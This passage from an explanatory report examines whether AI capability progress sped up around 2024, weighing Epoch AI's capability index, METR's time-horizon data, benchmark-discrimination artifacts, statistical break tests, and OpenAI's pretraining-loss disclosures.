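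They also had to choose a zero and a unit, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. They gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale, compared with 150 on Epoch AI's present scale.

When Epoch AI adds benchmarks or corrects old scores, the index values of existing models change. In Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In its September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 was just ahead, by 153.3 to 153.1. Corrections to a single benchmark can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43 percent of the problems in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, had errors. Epoch AI therefore rescales the scores, counting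 a score of 40 percent as about 70 percent.

### The evidence for a speed-up

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best capability scores over time and estimated from the data the breakpoint, the date at which the slope changes. The best score rose by 0.352 units per year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units per year afterwards. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken three years, and at the later rate about a year and a half. The speed-up fell just short of the doubling that the researchers had set as their threshold, and the same method often detected speed-ups in simulated data that had none.

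Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on index scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the breakpoint and 15.5 after it. The best estimate of the breakpoint is April 8, 2024, with a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The later rate may be between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up around the same time, in October 2024, but by only 40 percent.

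The fullest comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which covers four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several math benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another was a line that could bend once, and a third was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five steepened in different ways, and the most extreme of them reaches infinity on a finite date.

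Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, compared the curve's predictions with the scores of later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. The main measure was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases.

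Three of the four measures had accelerated, and on those the pair of separate lines gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast, so there was both a jump and an acceleration. Several of the steepening curves also forecast well, so the data cannot establish the exact rate. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, the single straight line did best.

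By September 2026, Epoch AI had enough new models to estimate that ECI scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. The forecasting test and these newer estimates make it unlikely that the bend is just noise. But all eight curves describe the same index values. If the index exaggerates recent gains, a curve that includes the exaggeration will forecast the next index value better than one that leaves it out.

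### Whether reasoning models caused it

The estimated breakpoint in April 2024 comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, but those models could still be the cause. The method may have put the date too early because Epoch AI's two lines had to meet at the breakpoint and so could not represent a jump.

In Epoch AI's separate trends for reasoning models and other models, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points higher in September 2024, or roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards. A method that forces them to meet will therefore tend to place the break months too early if nothing changed until the first reasoning model came out.

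The scores of models without reasoning, the older kind, are harder to explain away. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later Claude 3 Opus set a record for these models with just 126.5. Over the next 12 months, the record rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The average of six points a year combines a year of almost no progress with one nearly as fast as the later trend for reasoning models.

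GPT-4's score has a 90 percent interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so the first year may not have been as flat as it looks. If the pattern is real, something other than step-by-step reasoning must have contributed. Epoch AI lists several changes that developers made over the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. In principle, such training could also improve models that do not reason at length. A change in the tests is another possible explanation.

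### The discrimination argument

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a change in slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. Critics reply that the bend in 2024 could have come from the benchmarks.

Researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onward, most of them in math, coding and multi-step problems. By the critics' calculation, these distinguish stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks did. They also test what reasoning models are best at. On this account, models may have improved at a steady rate while Epoch AI's set of tests became more sensitive to the kind of improvement developers were making.

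The tests and the trend both changed in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives release dates for 39 benchmarks, 22 of which came out in 2024 or 2025. The first of those 22, OSWorld, appeared on April 11, 2024, three days after Epoch AI's best estimate of the breakpoint. The dates are this close partly by luck, since the breakpoint could be months off and testers can run an older model on a newer benchmark.

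The formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so sharper benchmarks do not by themselves create a false acceleration. If Epoch AI has estimated a steep slope correctly, the formula converts a large rise in the score into a modest rise in capability. The critics can be right only if this correction fails, which could happen in three ways.

The fit may make the new benchmarks' slopes too shallow. Its penalty on extreme values pulls the slopes toward one another, and the critics found that without it the new benchmarks' slopes were about twice as steep as the old ones'. If the true ratio is 2 and the fit uses 1.5, the index will exaggerate gains on the new benchmarks by about a third. Correcting for this lowers the later rate from 15.5 points a year to 11.6, which is still 40 percent faster than the earlier 8.3. This rough calculation assumes that the old benchmarks measured all the earlier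 progress and the new ones all the later progress. It also assumes that the estimate without the penalty is accurate, although the penalty is there to stop noisy scores from producing extreme slopes.

The formula also assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Some benchmarks may not, such as a test with many easy questions and a few that are almost impossible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and the line predicted scores about as well. We therefore cannot tell from the scores which shape is right, and the estimated size of a gain depends on the shape used.

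The most serious possibility is that the index began to measure a different mix of skills. Suppose that models steadily gain 5 points a year in general knowledge and 15 in reasoning, and that old benchmarks depend 80 percent on knowledge and 20 percent on reasoning, while new ones do the reverse. Scores will then rise 7 points a year on the old benchmarks and 13 on the new ones. When the index moves from the old set to the new, progress will seem to speed up by about 85 percent, although neither skill has improved any faster. Epoch AI estimated almost exactly this increase for 2024, but the match comes from the numbers chosen for this example and is not evidence that the mix of skills changed.

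Archaeologists who used a list of traits drawn from Europe had the same problem, because such a list shows the most progress wherever people came to live most like Upper Paleolithic Europeans.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the choice of benchmarks, but their checks do not settle this point. When they dropped benchmarks at random, the average rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95 percent of trials. Random removal leaves a similar mix of old and new tests, so any effect of a shift in skills would remain. They also compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that developers ignore, to see whether companies were tuning models to particular tests. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be chance. All of those benchmarks dated from 2024 or later, so the comparison cannot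 show whether old and new tests differ.

### The join in METR's task set

METR's time horizon rests on different data, so its acceleration might seem to confirm the one in ECI. The critics argue that it could have the same flaw. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by Alexander Barry, describes a suite of 228 tasks from three sources. There are 66 very short software actions (called SWAA), 157 longer tasks (HCAST) and five AI research tasks (RE-Bench). METR fits almost the same curve as Epoch AI:

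P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon and β is the slope. Each model has its own slope, which is the same for every task, so its curve can't be shallow for short tasks and steep for long ones.

The critics think the apparent speed-up could be an artifact of task length. A long task resembles a chain of short actions, like the 50-step tasks described earlier, so success on it should rise more sharply with ability than success on a short task. In METR's results, the share of tasks solved starts to rise faster once the best models have solved about a quarter of them, near the point where they run out of short tasks. Steady improvement could therefore look slow while models were working through the short tasks and fast once they reached the long ones. If so, ECI and the time horizon agree because they share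 this artifact, and together they are not much better evidence than either alone.

An experiment in METR's note seems to support this. Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which also raised its estimates for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. The critics take this as a sign that short and long tasks need different slopes. Barry gives a simpler explanation, that the curve doesn't allow enough for occasional mistakes on easy tasks.

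METR had also found that its own error made every model's curve too shallow. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. So a poorly fitted slope can exaggerate progress, as the critics suspect.

But these effects are too small, or come too late, to explain much of the change in 2024. In the data that Epoch AI used, the longest horizon doubled about five times between November 2023 and November 2025, from 9 minutes to 289. A 20 percent correction is about a third of one doubling. METR found that dropping the 66 short tasks changed its results by less than 10 percent, or about a seventh of a doubling. Removing the failures on short tasks substantially lowered the horizon of only one model, Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

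Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI could also explain the speed-up. The longest horizon went from 9 minutes to 30 between November 2023 and October 2024, so models were crossing this range, where small gains in ability lengthen the horizon a lot, at about the time of the speed-up. If this were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed afterwards, but the horizon doubled more than three times in the next 13 months.

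The time horizon has other weaknesses. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of that length in the original suite. METR's note treats the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. For Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the horizon by 40 percent, mostly because of a few RE-Bench tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

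Neither Epoch AI nor METR seems to have answered the discrimination argument directly, and METR's *Notes*, its list of informal research updates, had no entry on it as of mid-November 2026. The most relevant test would be to give each task its own slope, as ECI does with each benchmark, and see how the horizons change. Barry's note, which came before the argument, mentions that METR had not yet tried this. Until someone redraws the trend this way, the join could still account for part of the acceleration, though the effect of dropping the short tasks suggests that part would be small.

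### WeirdML as a control

Researchers use a negative control to check whether an effect disappears when its suspected cause is absent. The critics treat WeirdML as a rough negative control because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it has no join between older tests with shallow slopes and newer ones with steep slopes. The acceleration does not appear in WeirdML, as the critics would expect if the joins caused it.

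The math index fits their account less clearly. Its only component from before 2024, a set of competition problems called MATH Level 5, discriminates 30 to 40 percent less sharply than the later ones. The index did accelerate, but the critics think it accelerated less than ECI, which would be consistent with a smaller change in discrimination having a smaller effect. They call this a tentative reading of a graph.

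If all abilities had sped up as much as ECI suggests, the speed-up should have been visible in WeirdML scores, given enough data, despite WeirdML's shallow slope. Near the middle of WeirdML's range, each ECI point corresponds to about two percentage points. Progress of 6 ECI points a year would therefore raise a model's expected score by about 12 percentage points a year, and progress of 14 would raise it by about 28.

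Epoch AI may not have had enough early WeirdML data to detect a break. It had only about a year of results for models from before the reasoning era, and a slope estimated from one year of releases is very uncertain. The first WeirdML forecasts in its test used data up to January 2025, several months after reasoning models appeared, while those for ECI and the time horizon could start in the first half of 2024. Its method was therefore much less likely to find a break in WeirdML, even if there was one.

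Epoch AI also suggests why WeirdML might really have improved more steadily. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused on training them for such conditions. The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and math, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML's steadier trend is therefore evidence against a speed-up in every kind of task, but it is consistent with either a measurement artifact or a real speed-up limited to the tasks developers were targeting.

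The case for a real speed-up is strongest in programming, where the time horizon changed little when METR removed the short tasks. It is weaker for AI capability in general, because ECI combines many benchmarks, and the mix of skills they test changed in the same year that the trend did.

### A test that could settle the dispute

To tell whether the models or the tests had changed, researchers would need to run old and new models on one fixed set of questions with equal discrimination. A given improvement in ability would then have the same effect on the odds of a correct answer to every question, easy or hard. If improvement still sped up in 2024, the new benchmarks could not have caused it, but a straight trend would mean that ECI's acceleration was largely an artifact.

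The questions would have to cover a wide range of difficulty. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are 36 ECI points apart, but scores on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI rise from 20 to 80 percent over only 13 points. Testers could use several groups of equally steep questions, each group starting at the difficulty where the previous one ends. They would also need to estimate the questions' slopes on a separate set of models, or they might choose questions that happened to separate the models they wanted to compare.

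Even with equal discrimination, testers would still have to choose which skills to include. A fixed set of only math problems might show a genuine acceleration in math without measuring other abilities. Testers should therefore group the questions by skill and publish a trend for each group. Epoch AI already publishes separate versions of ECI for software and math, but *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they are unsuitable for studying long-term trends because they take their benchmark slopes and difficulties from the general index.

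Many closed models from 2023 have been retired, so most of the older models in such a test would have to be open-weight ones, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. These were several points behind the best closed models of their time. The test would show whether open-weight models improved faster from 2024, which is strong but indirect evidence about the frontier. In the meantime, without running new tests, METR could refit its results with a separate slope for each task, and Epoch AI could publish the 2024 breakpoint with and without the penalty on slopes.

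## Statistical tests for a break in a trend

Even a perfectly built index would be somewhat noisy. Models score a little above or below their true level, companies release them at irregular intervals, and a few good results in a row can look like a new trend. Before calling a bend in the trend line an acceleration, an analyst needs to know how often chance alone would produce a bend that large.

### Fitting one line and then two

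The usual breakpoint test compares two descriptions of the same scores:

one line: score = *a* + *bt*

two joined lines: score = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Here *t* is time and *τ* is the date of the break. The term with *c* is zero before *τ* and grows steadily after it, so the slope changes from *b* to *b* + *c* without a jump in level. The analyst fits the lines for each possible date by minimizing the sum of squared gaps between the lines and the scores, and then chooses the date with the smallest sum.

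Epoch AI's September data contain 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. A single line fitted to their ECI scores rises by 14.2 points a year, with a residual sum of squares of 14.7. The best fit with two joined lines rises by 12.7 points a year until late October 2025 and 17.4 afterward, which at face value is a 37 percent speedup. This fit reduces the residual sum of squares to 10.5.

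But two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because the analyst can set *c* to zero, so the extra parameters need a penalty. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better, to choose between one line and two in its April study. With *n* scores, the better fit lowers the BIC by *n* × ln(old sum ÷ new sum), which is about 4.4 here, and each extra parameter raises it by ln(*n*), or about 2.6. The two extra parameters, *c* and the break date *τ*, raise it by 5.1 in total, so the single line is narrowly preferred. An analyst who forgot to count the date as a parameter would add only 2.6 and report an acceleration.

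### The cost of searching for a date

The analyst chose October 2025 as the date of the break because it gave the best fit. If someone had named that date in advance, a standard test would give about a 7 percent chance of a bend this large without any real change. Allowing for the search over dates roughly doubles that chance. Archaeologists have the same problem when they single out the oldest of many dated beads.

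In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a date fixed in advance. In 1993 Donald Andrews showed how much stricter the test must be when researchers search the data for the date. In a simple case, where one coefficient may change and the search covers the middle 70 percent of the data, the test statistic must exceed about 8.7 instead of 3.8 to keep false alarms at 5 percent. For a series as short as 13 models, simulation is safer. The analyst generates thousands of series with no break, runs the same search on each, and counts how often the largest apparent break is at least as large as the one in the real data.

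Monitoring adds a further difficulty, because people check again whenever a new model comes out. An ordinary 5 percent test, repeated as data accumulate, has about a 14 percent chance of giving a false alarm somewhere in five checks and 19 percent in ten. Sequential tests set the threshold for the whole period of monitoring instead of for each check. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Ewan Page introduced in 1954. A common version is:

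*S* (new) = max(0, *S* (old) + *z* − 0.5)

Here *z* is the distance of the new score above the old trend, divided by the usual scatter around the trend. *S* builds up while scores are high and falls when they aren't. If the alarm goes off when *S* passes 4, false alarms occur on average once in 336 scores. AI companies have been setting ECI records about seven times a year, so a false alarm would occur about once in 48 years.

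Even with this low rate, the alarm can detect a change quickly. The 13 records scatter around their line by about 1.2 points. If progress became twice as fast, each new record would be about two points further above the old line than the one before, and the alarm would typically go off at the second record, three or four months after the change. If the scatter were 3.5 points, the alarm would typically go off at the fifth record, nearly nine months after the change.

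These figures hold only if the analyst knows the old trend exactly. A line fitted to 13 models has errors that grow as it extends into the future. If its slope is slightly too low, later models will score above it, and *S* will build up as if progress had accelerated.

### How well a simulated alarm worked

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used a simpler detection rule, based on the same two-line fit they applied to the 2024 data. The rule flags an acceleration if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set ratio. They tested it on synthetic data, where they knew whether progress had sped up.

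The researchers simulate 600 models spread over the years 2020 to 2030. True capability rises along a straight line until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, with random noise added. The simulation also has 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty rises at a constant rate throughout. Each model receives scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores near 0 or 100 percent. They then estimate every model's capability from the remaining scores, as they would with real scores.

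With moderate noise, they detected a doubled rate within two to three months when all the models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection 4.1 times slower on average, so a change that took two months to detect would take about eight. Detection was 27 percent faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little. A fourfold speed-up was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

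In simulations without any acceleration, Ho and colleagues found that the rule still gave false alarms 38 percent of the time on average, with a range of 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. One likely reason is that the rule compares two slopes without allowing for the uncertainty in either. Three records spread over three months, with a scatter of 1.2 points, determine a slope only to within about 6.5 points a year, which is nearly half the rate of progress.

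This alarm detects accelerations quickly, but its frequent false alarms make it weaker evidence that an acceleration is real. Suppose that real accelerations occur in 10 percent of monitored periods and that the alarm catches 90 percent of them. Over 1,000 periods, it would give 90 correct alarms and, at the average false-alarm rate of 38 percent, 342 false ones. The chance that a given alarm was correct would therefore be about 21 percent.

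| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 14% | 42% |
| 38% | 21% |
| 54% | 16% |

The absence of an alarm would be much more informative, since it lowers the chance of an acceleration from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method with other evidence to flag periods for investigation. They call it "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that sequential tests might do better.

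The real false-alarm rate could be higher than the simulated one. The simulated noise follows a bell curve, but the real scores passed only one of four tests for that shape, and occasional extreme scores would cause more false alarms. The simulation's false alarms also come only from chance, because it leaves out the main concern about 2024, which is that the benchmarks may have begun to measure a different mix of skills.

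### Why a series of records can mislead

Ho and colleagues, like most people who track AI, focused on models that set a record when they came out. This keeps small and cheap models from lowering the trend, but it also means the trend can never fall. The age of the oldest known bead is the same kind of record, since further digging can raise it but not lower it, unless someone finds a mistake.

The frequency of releases also matters. Suppose ability inside the companies grows steadily by 14 points a year. If they release a model every six months, the public record is on average three months old. If they switch to monthly releases, it is on average only two weeks old. During the switch, the public record gains about three extra points, equal to two and a half months of progress, even though ability inside the companies is growing no faster than before.

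Release habits have changed greatly. Stewart reports that GPT-4 led ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, while no later model had led for much more than three months as of July 2026. This change could explain some of the apparent acceleration since 2023.

More releases also mean more chances for a lucky score. If ECI scores have a typical error of two points, the highest score among five equally capable models will be on average 2.3 points too high, and the highest among 20 will be 3.7 points too high. Going from five models to 20 would therefore raise the record by 1.4 points, or five weeks of progress, even if no model were more capable.

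Chance error in the scores can keep a model out of the series even if it is as good as the record holder. Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 followed in July with 161.1 and 161.6. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so either of the later models might be better than Fable 5, but neither counts toward the trend. The trend line is also based only on records up to Fable 5, so it ignores the time since then without a new record. Extended to September 1, the line reaches 165.2, but the record on that date was still 162.5.

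Epoch AI prepared its data in several ways to deal with these problems. One version keeps only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. This removes most of the bias toward lucky scores, because disappointing models stay in the data. It also gives companies some control over the data, since they decide which models get a new number.

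A second version carries the best score forward each day until a new model beats it, so a long wait counts as a period without progress. A third, daily interpolation, draws a straight line from each record to the next and reads off a value for every day. Ten small steps and one large step between the same two scores then produce nearly the same line, so more frequent releases no longer look like faster progress. However, the values between records are invented, and the days after the latest record have no value until a new record is set.

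Daily values can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 13 reasoning records span 635 days, but turning them into 635 daily scores doesn't provide 635 independent observations. A test that treated them as independent would find a break in almost any small fluctuation. Epoch AI therefore removed whole blocks of days at a time when it checked how stable its results were. Its broad conclusions about 2024 held in every version, so release frequency probably doesn't explain all of that speed-up.

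### Claude Fable 5.2

Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI score of 174. The trend from Epoch AI's September data reaches 167.9 on November 9, the model's release date according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 was therefore about six points, or five months of progress, ahead of the trend.

A score of 174 is almost exactly at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a new record on that date. If the range is right, the old trend would produce a score at least that high about one time in 20. If the errors are independent, someone who checks seven records a year against such ranges has about a 30 percent chance of seeing at least one above its range. So the score is surprising, but not enough on its own to rule out chance.

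Uncertainty about the slope explains only a small part of the lead. A simple fit to the 13 published scores gives a 90 percent interval for the slope of about 13 to 15 points a year, and puts the line's November value within 1.5 points of 167.9. Errors in the models' scores could matter more. If Fable 5.2's score is as uncertain as Fable 5's, its lead could be from three to nine points.

The scoring scale may also have changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but the November newsletter gave it 169. If Epoch AI's revisions raised the scores of all the leading models by about three points, the old trend line should have risen too, and Fable 5.2 would be only three points above it. If only GPT-6 Astra's score changed, Fable 5.2 is still six points above it. Epoch AI could settle this by refitting the trend to the November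 scores.

Hong puts GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of ECI. Because two companies reached nearly the same level within weeks, a lucky result for one model is less plausible. But both scores depend on the same index, so an error in its scale would affect both. And because the models came out so close together, their scores provide almost no information about the slope.

A jump and an acceleration fit the score of 174 about equally well. If the rate of progress had doubled when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the trend line would have been 5.9 points above the old one by November 9. No model set a new record over the summer, which is some evidence against a change as early as June, but a later and sharper one is possible. The table shows what the best models should score in 2027 if the lead was noise, if it was a jump of six points, or if the rate also doubled from November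 onward.

| Date | Noise: back to the old trend | Jump, then the old rate | Jump, then double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9, 2027 | 171 | 178 | 181 |
| May 9, 2027 | 175 | 181 | 188 |
| November 9, 2027 | 182 | 188 | 202 |

If the lead was noise, new models would set no records until about mid-April 2027, when the old trend reaches 174. A chart of records would be flat, so analysts should also look at the main releases. Two or three leading models scoring near 171 in February would be good evidence that progress was still on the old trend, provided Epoch AI had put all the scores on the same scale.

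Separating a jump from a steeper slope takes longer. Suppose records keep arriving every seven or eight weeks, and an analyst wants a 90 percent chance of recognizing a steeper slope and no more than a 5 percent chance of mistaking a simple jump for one. The number of further records needed depends on how much they scatter:

| Change in slope | Scatter of 1.2 points | Scatter of 2.3 points |
|---|---|---|
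| Doubles | 3 records (5 months) | 5 records (9 months) |
| Rises by half | 5 records (9 months) | 8 records (14 months) |

These counts start from Fable 5.2, which attracted attention because its score was high. If the score was high partly by luck, the slope after it would look too shallow, so a careful analyst would leave Fable 5.2 out and wait for one more record. The answer could also depend on the definition of a main release. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as an upgrade to an existing model, so an analyst who excludes minor variants would have to decide whether to count it.

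### Safety measures triggered by faster progress

Five to nine months is a long time for a company or regulator to wait. The trade-off between false and late alarms matters in practice because some researchers want a measured speed-up to trigger safety measures. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most direct proposal in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They argue that AI companies define their danger thresholds so differently, and often rely so heavily on private tests, that outsiders can't compare the thresholds or check whether a model has crossed one. This gives companies a reason to match the weakest rule among their competitors.

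Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, measured in a shared way, that any company could exceed. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would base the minimum on expected harm. Automated AI research doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm, but it could make many kinds worse, including loss of control over AI systems. For that risk, they propose measuring AI progress, establishing a baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. They believe such a threshold would already cover the language Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use.

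A public trend is easier to audit than a company's private judgment about how much of its research AI is doing, but it measures automation only indirectly. Reasoning models coincided with a faster trend in 2024, when AI was not running the laboratories, so a trigger based on a break in the trend could have given a false alarm. Such a trigger could also miss real automation. If companies were running short of computing power, for example, automated researchers might make up the difference and keep progress at its old rate.

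The check on a single new model is the weakest step, and it would not have settled the case of Fable 5.2. Requiring several later releases reduces mistakes but delays detection. If the rate has doubled, the best models will gain about 12 points instead of six during the five months it takes to collect three more records.

How likely an alarm must be to be real before it justifies a response depends on the response. If the chance is 21 percent, responding is worthwhile when missing a real acceleration would do more than about four times as much harm as responding to a false one. Repeating safety tests or asking a company for its internal data would easily meet that standard. A long pause in training might not, and companies that had to pause for several false alarms would have a strong reason to abandon the rule.

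A graded rule would suit these odds better than a single threshold. A first alarm could require new tests and a refit of the index to rule out a change of scale, while burdensome restrictions would take effect only if later models confirmed the faster trend. Companies could speed up that confirmation by scoring their unreleased models on the same benchmarks and giving the results to an auditor, since they have new versions to test far more often than the public does.

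## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies can test a model months before the public sees it, and they keep records that no outside test could reproduce. Their staff know how well each model predicts text before its later training, how much code colleagues merge and how much faster people think they are working. They also know how the company divides its computing power, which can change the pace of progress by itself. For example, if a company raises the share it uses for training from 20% to 40% by taking computing power away from serving customers, its models may improve faster even though its researchers are no more productive, and outsiders would see only the better models.

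Two unusually detailed accounts of such records became public in November 2026, one from OpenAI itself and one from outside evaluators who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Both suggest that progress had sped up sharply within about a year.

### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not trained on:

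loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero, and one that gave each 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69.

Pachocki puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. A small fall in the average loss can reflect a large gain on the few hard tokens, because many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy to guess.

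Loss avoids several problems with benchmarks. It has no pass mark, so it cannot turn a smooth gain into a jump. Testers can use the same text for years and don't have to choose prompts or tools. Safeguards don't interfere either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

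### The break in OpenAI's loss record

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by METR, fits two joined lines to OpenAI's loss data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take more than three years at the old rate, but about five and a half months at the new one.

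Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note that standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to training compute, predict a slowdown. In these formulas, loss approaches a floor. Suppose the floor is 0.5, so that GPT-4 was 0.41 above it, and that each year's growth in compute removes a tenth of the remaining gap. Loss would then fall by 0.041 in the first year, 0.037 in the second and 0.033 in the third. A sevenfold speed-up therefore requires a burst of extra compute, better data or better training methods. OpenAI could have had any of these without AI doing more of the research.

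The ratio of seven also depends on a long flat stretch before the break. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The rate of 0.022 a year therefore averages one early improvement, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with a plateau that only the larger GPT-4.5 interrupted.

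In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks the plateau explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up and used computing power it hadn't been able to use well.

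The published figures are consistent with this. Loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the model at 0.76, which existed by November 2026. That is a little under 0.06 a year, nearly three times the rate before the break and well under half the rate after it. If OpenAI was catching up, the decline should slow once the company has used up the backlog, but if better AI is speeding up research, the decline should stay fast or become faster. Nine months of data after the break are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

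### How the loss curve could mislead

OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, partly because developers have been training recent models more heavily on code. Such training can improve a model's predictions of code more than its predictions of everything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artifact but accepts that it could be, and he says the test set is small. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, newer models might also predict it better because they write code in similar ways.

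Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the objection about code on 19 open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov measured the loss of their base models (the models before later training) on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and the main finding hardly changed with the choice of text. This makes a general bias toward code a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out something peculiar to OpenAI's codebase, which outsiders cannot use as a test.

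A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also have distorted the published losses. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same text into 4 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.95. That rise is about half the total fall along METR's fitted line between late 2022 and early 2026. The switch could therefore have hidden real progress before the break and made the later speed-up look too large. It could not have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

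Even a perfect loss curve would miss some gains in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't change the loss. At 14 points a year, the 22-point gap equals about 19 months of progress. An analyst who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed most of the improvement between 2023 and late 2025, including the disputed speed-up of 2024.

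Ivanov predicted each open-weight model's ECI score from its loss and release date to estimate how much of the progress in AI does not show up in loss. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving. The 95 percent interval for that share is 35 to 75 percent. It is uncertain whether the same share holds for closed models.

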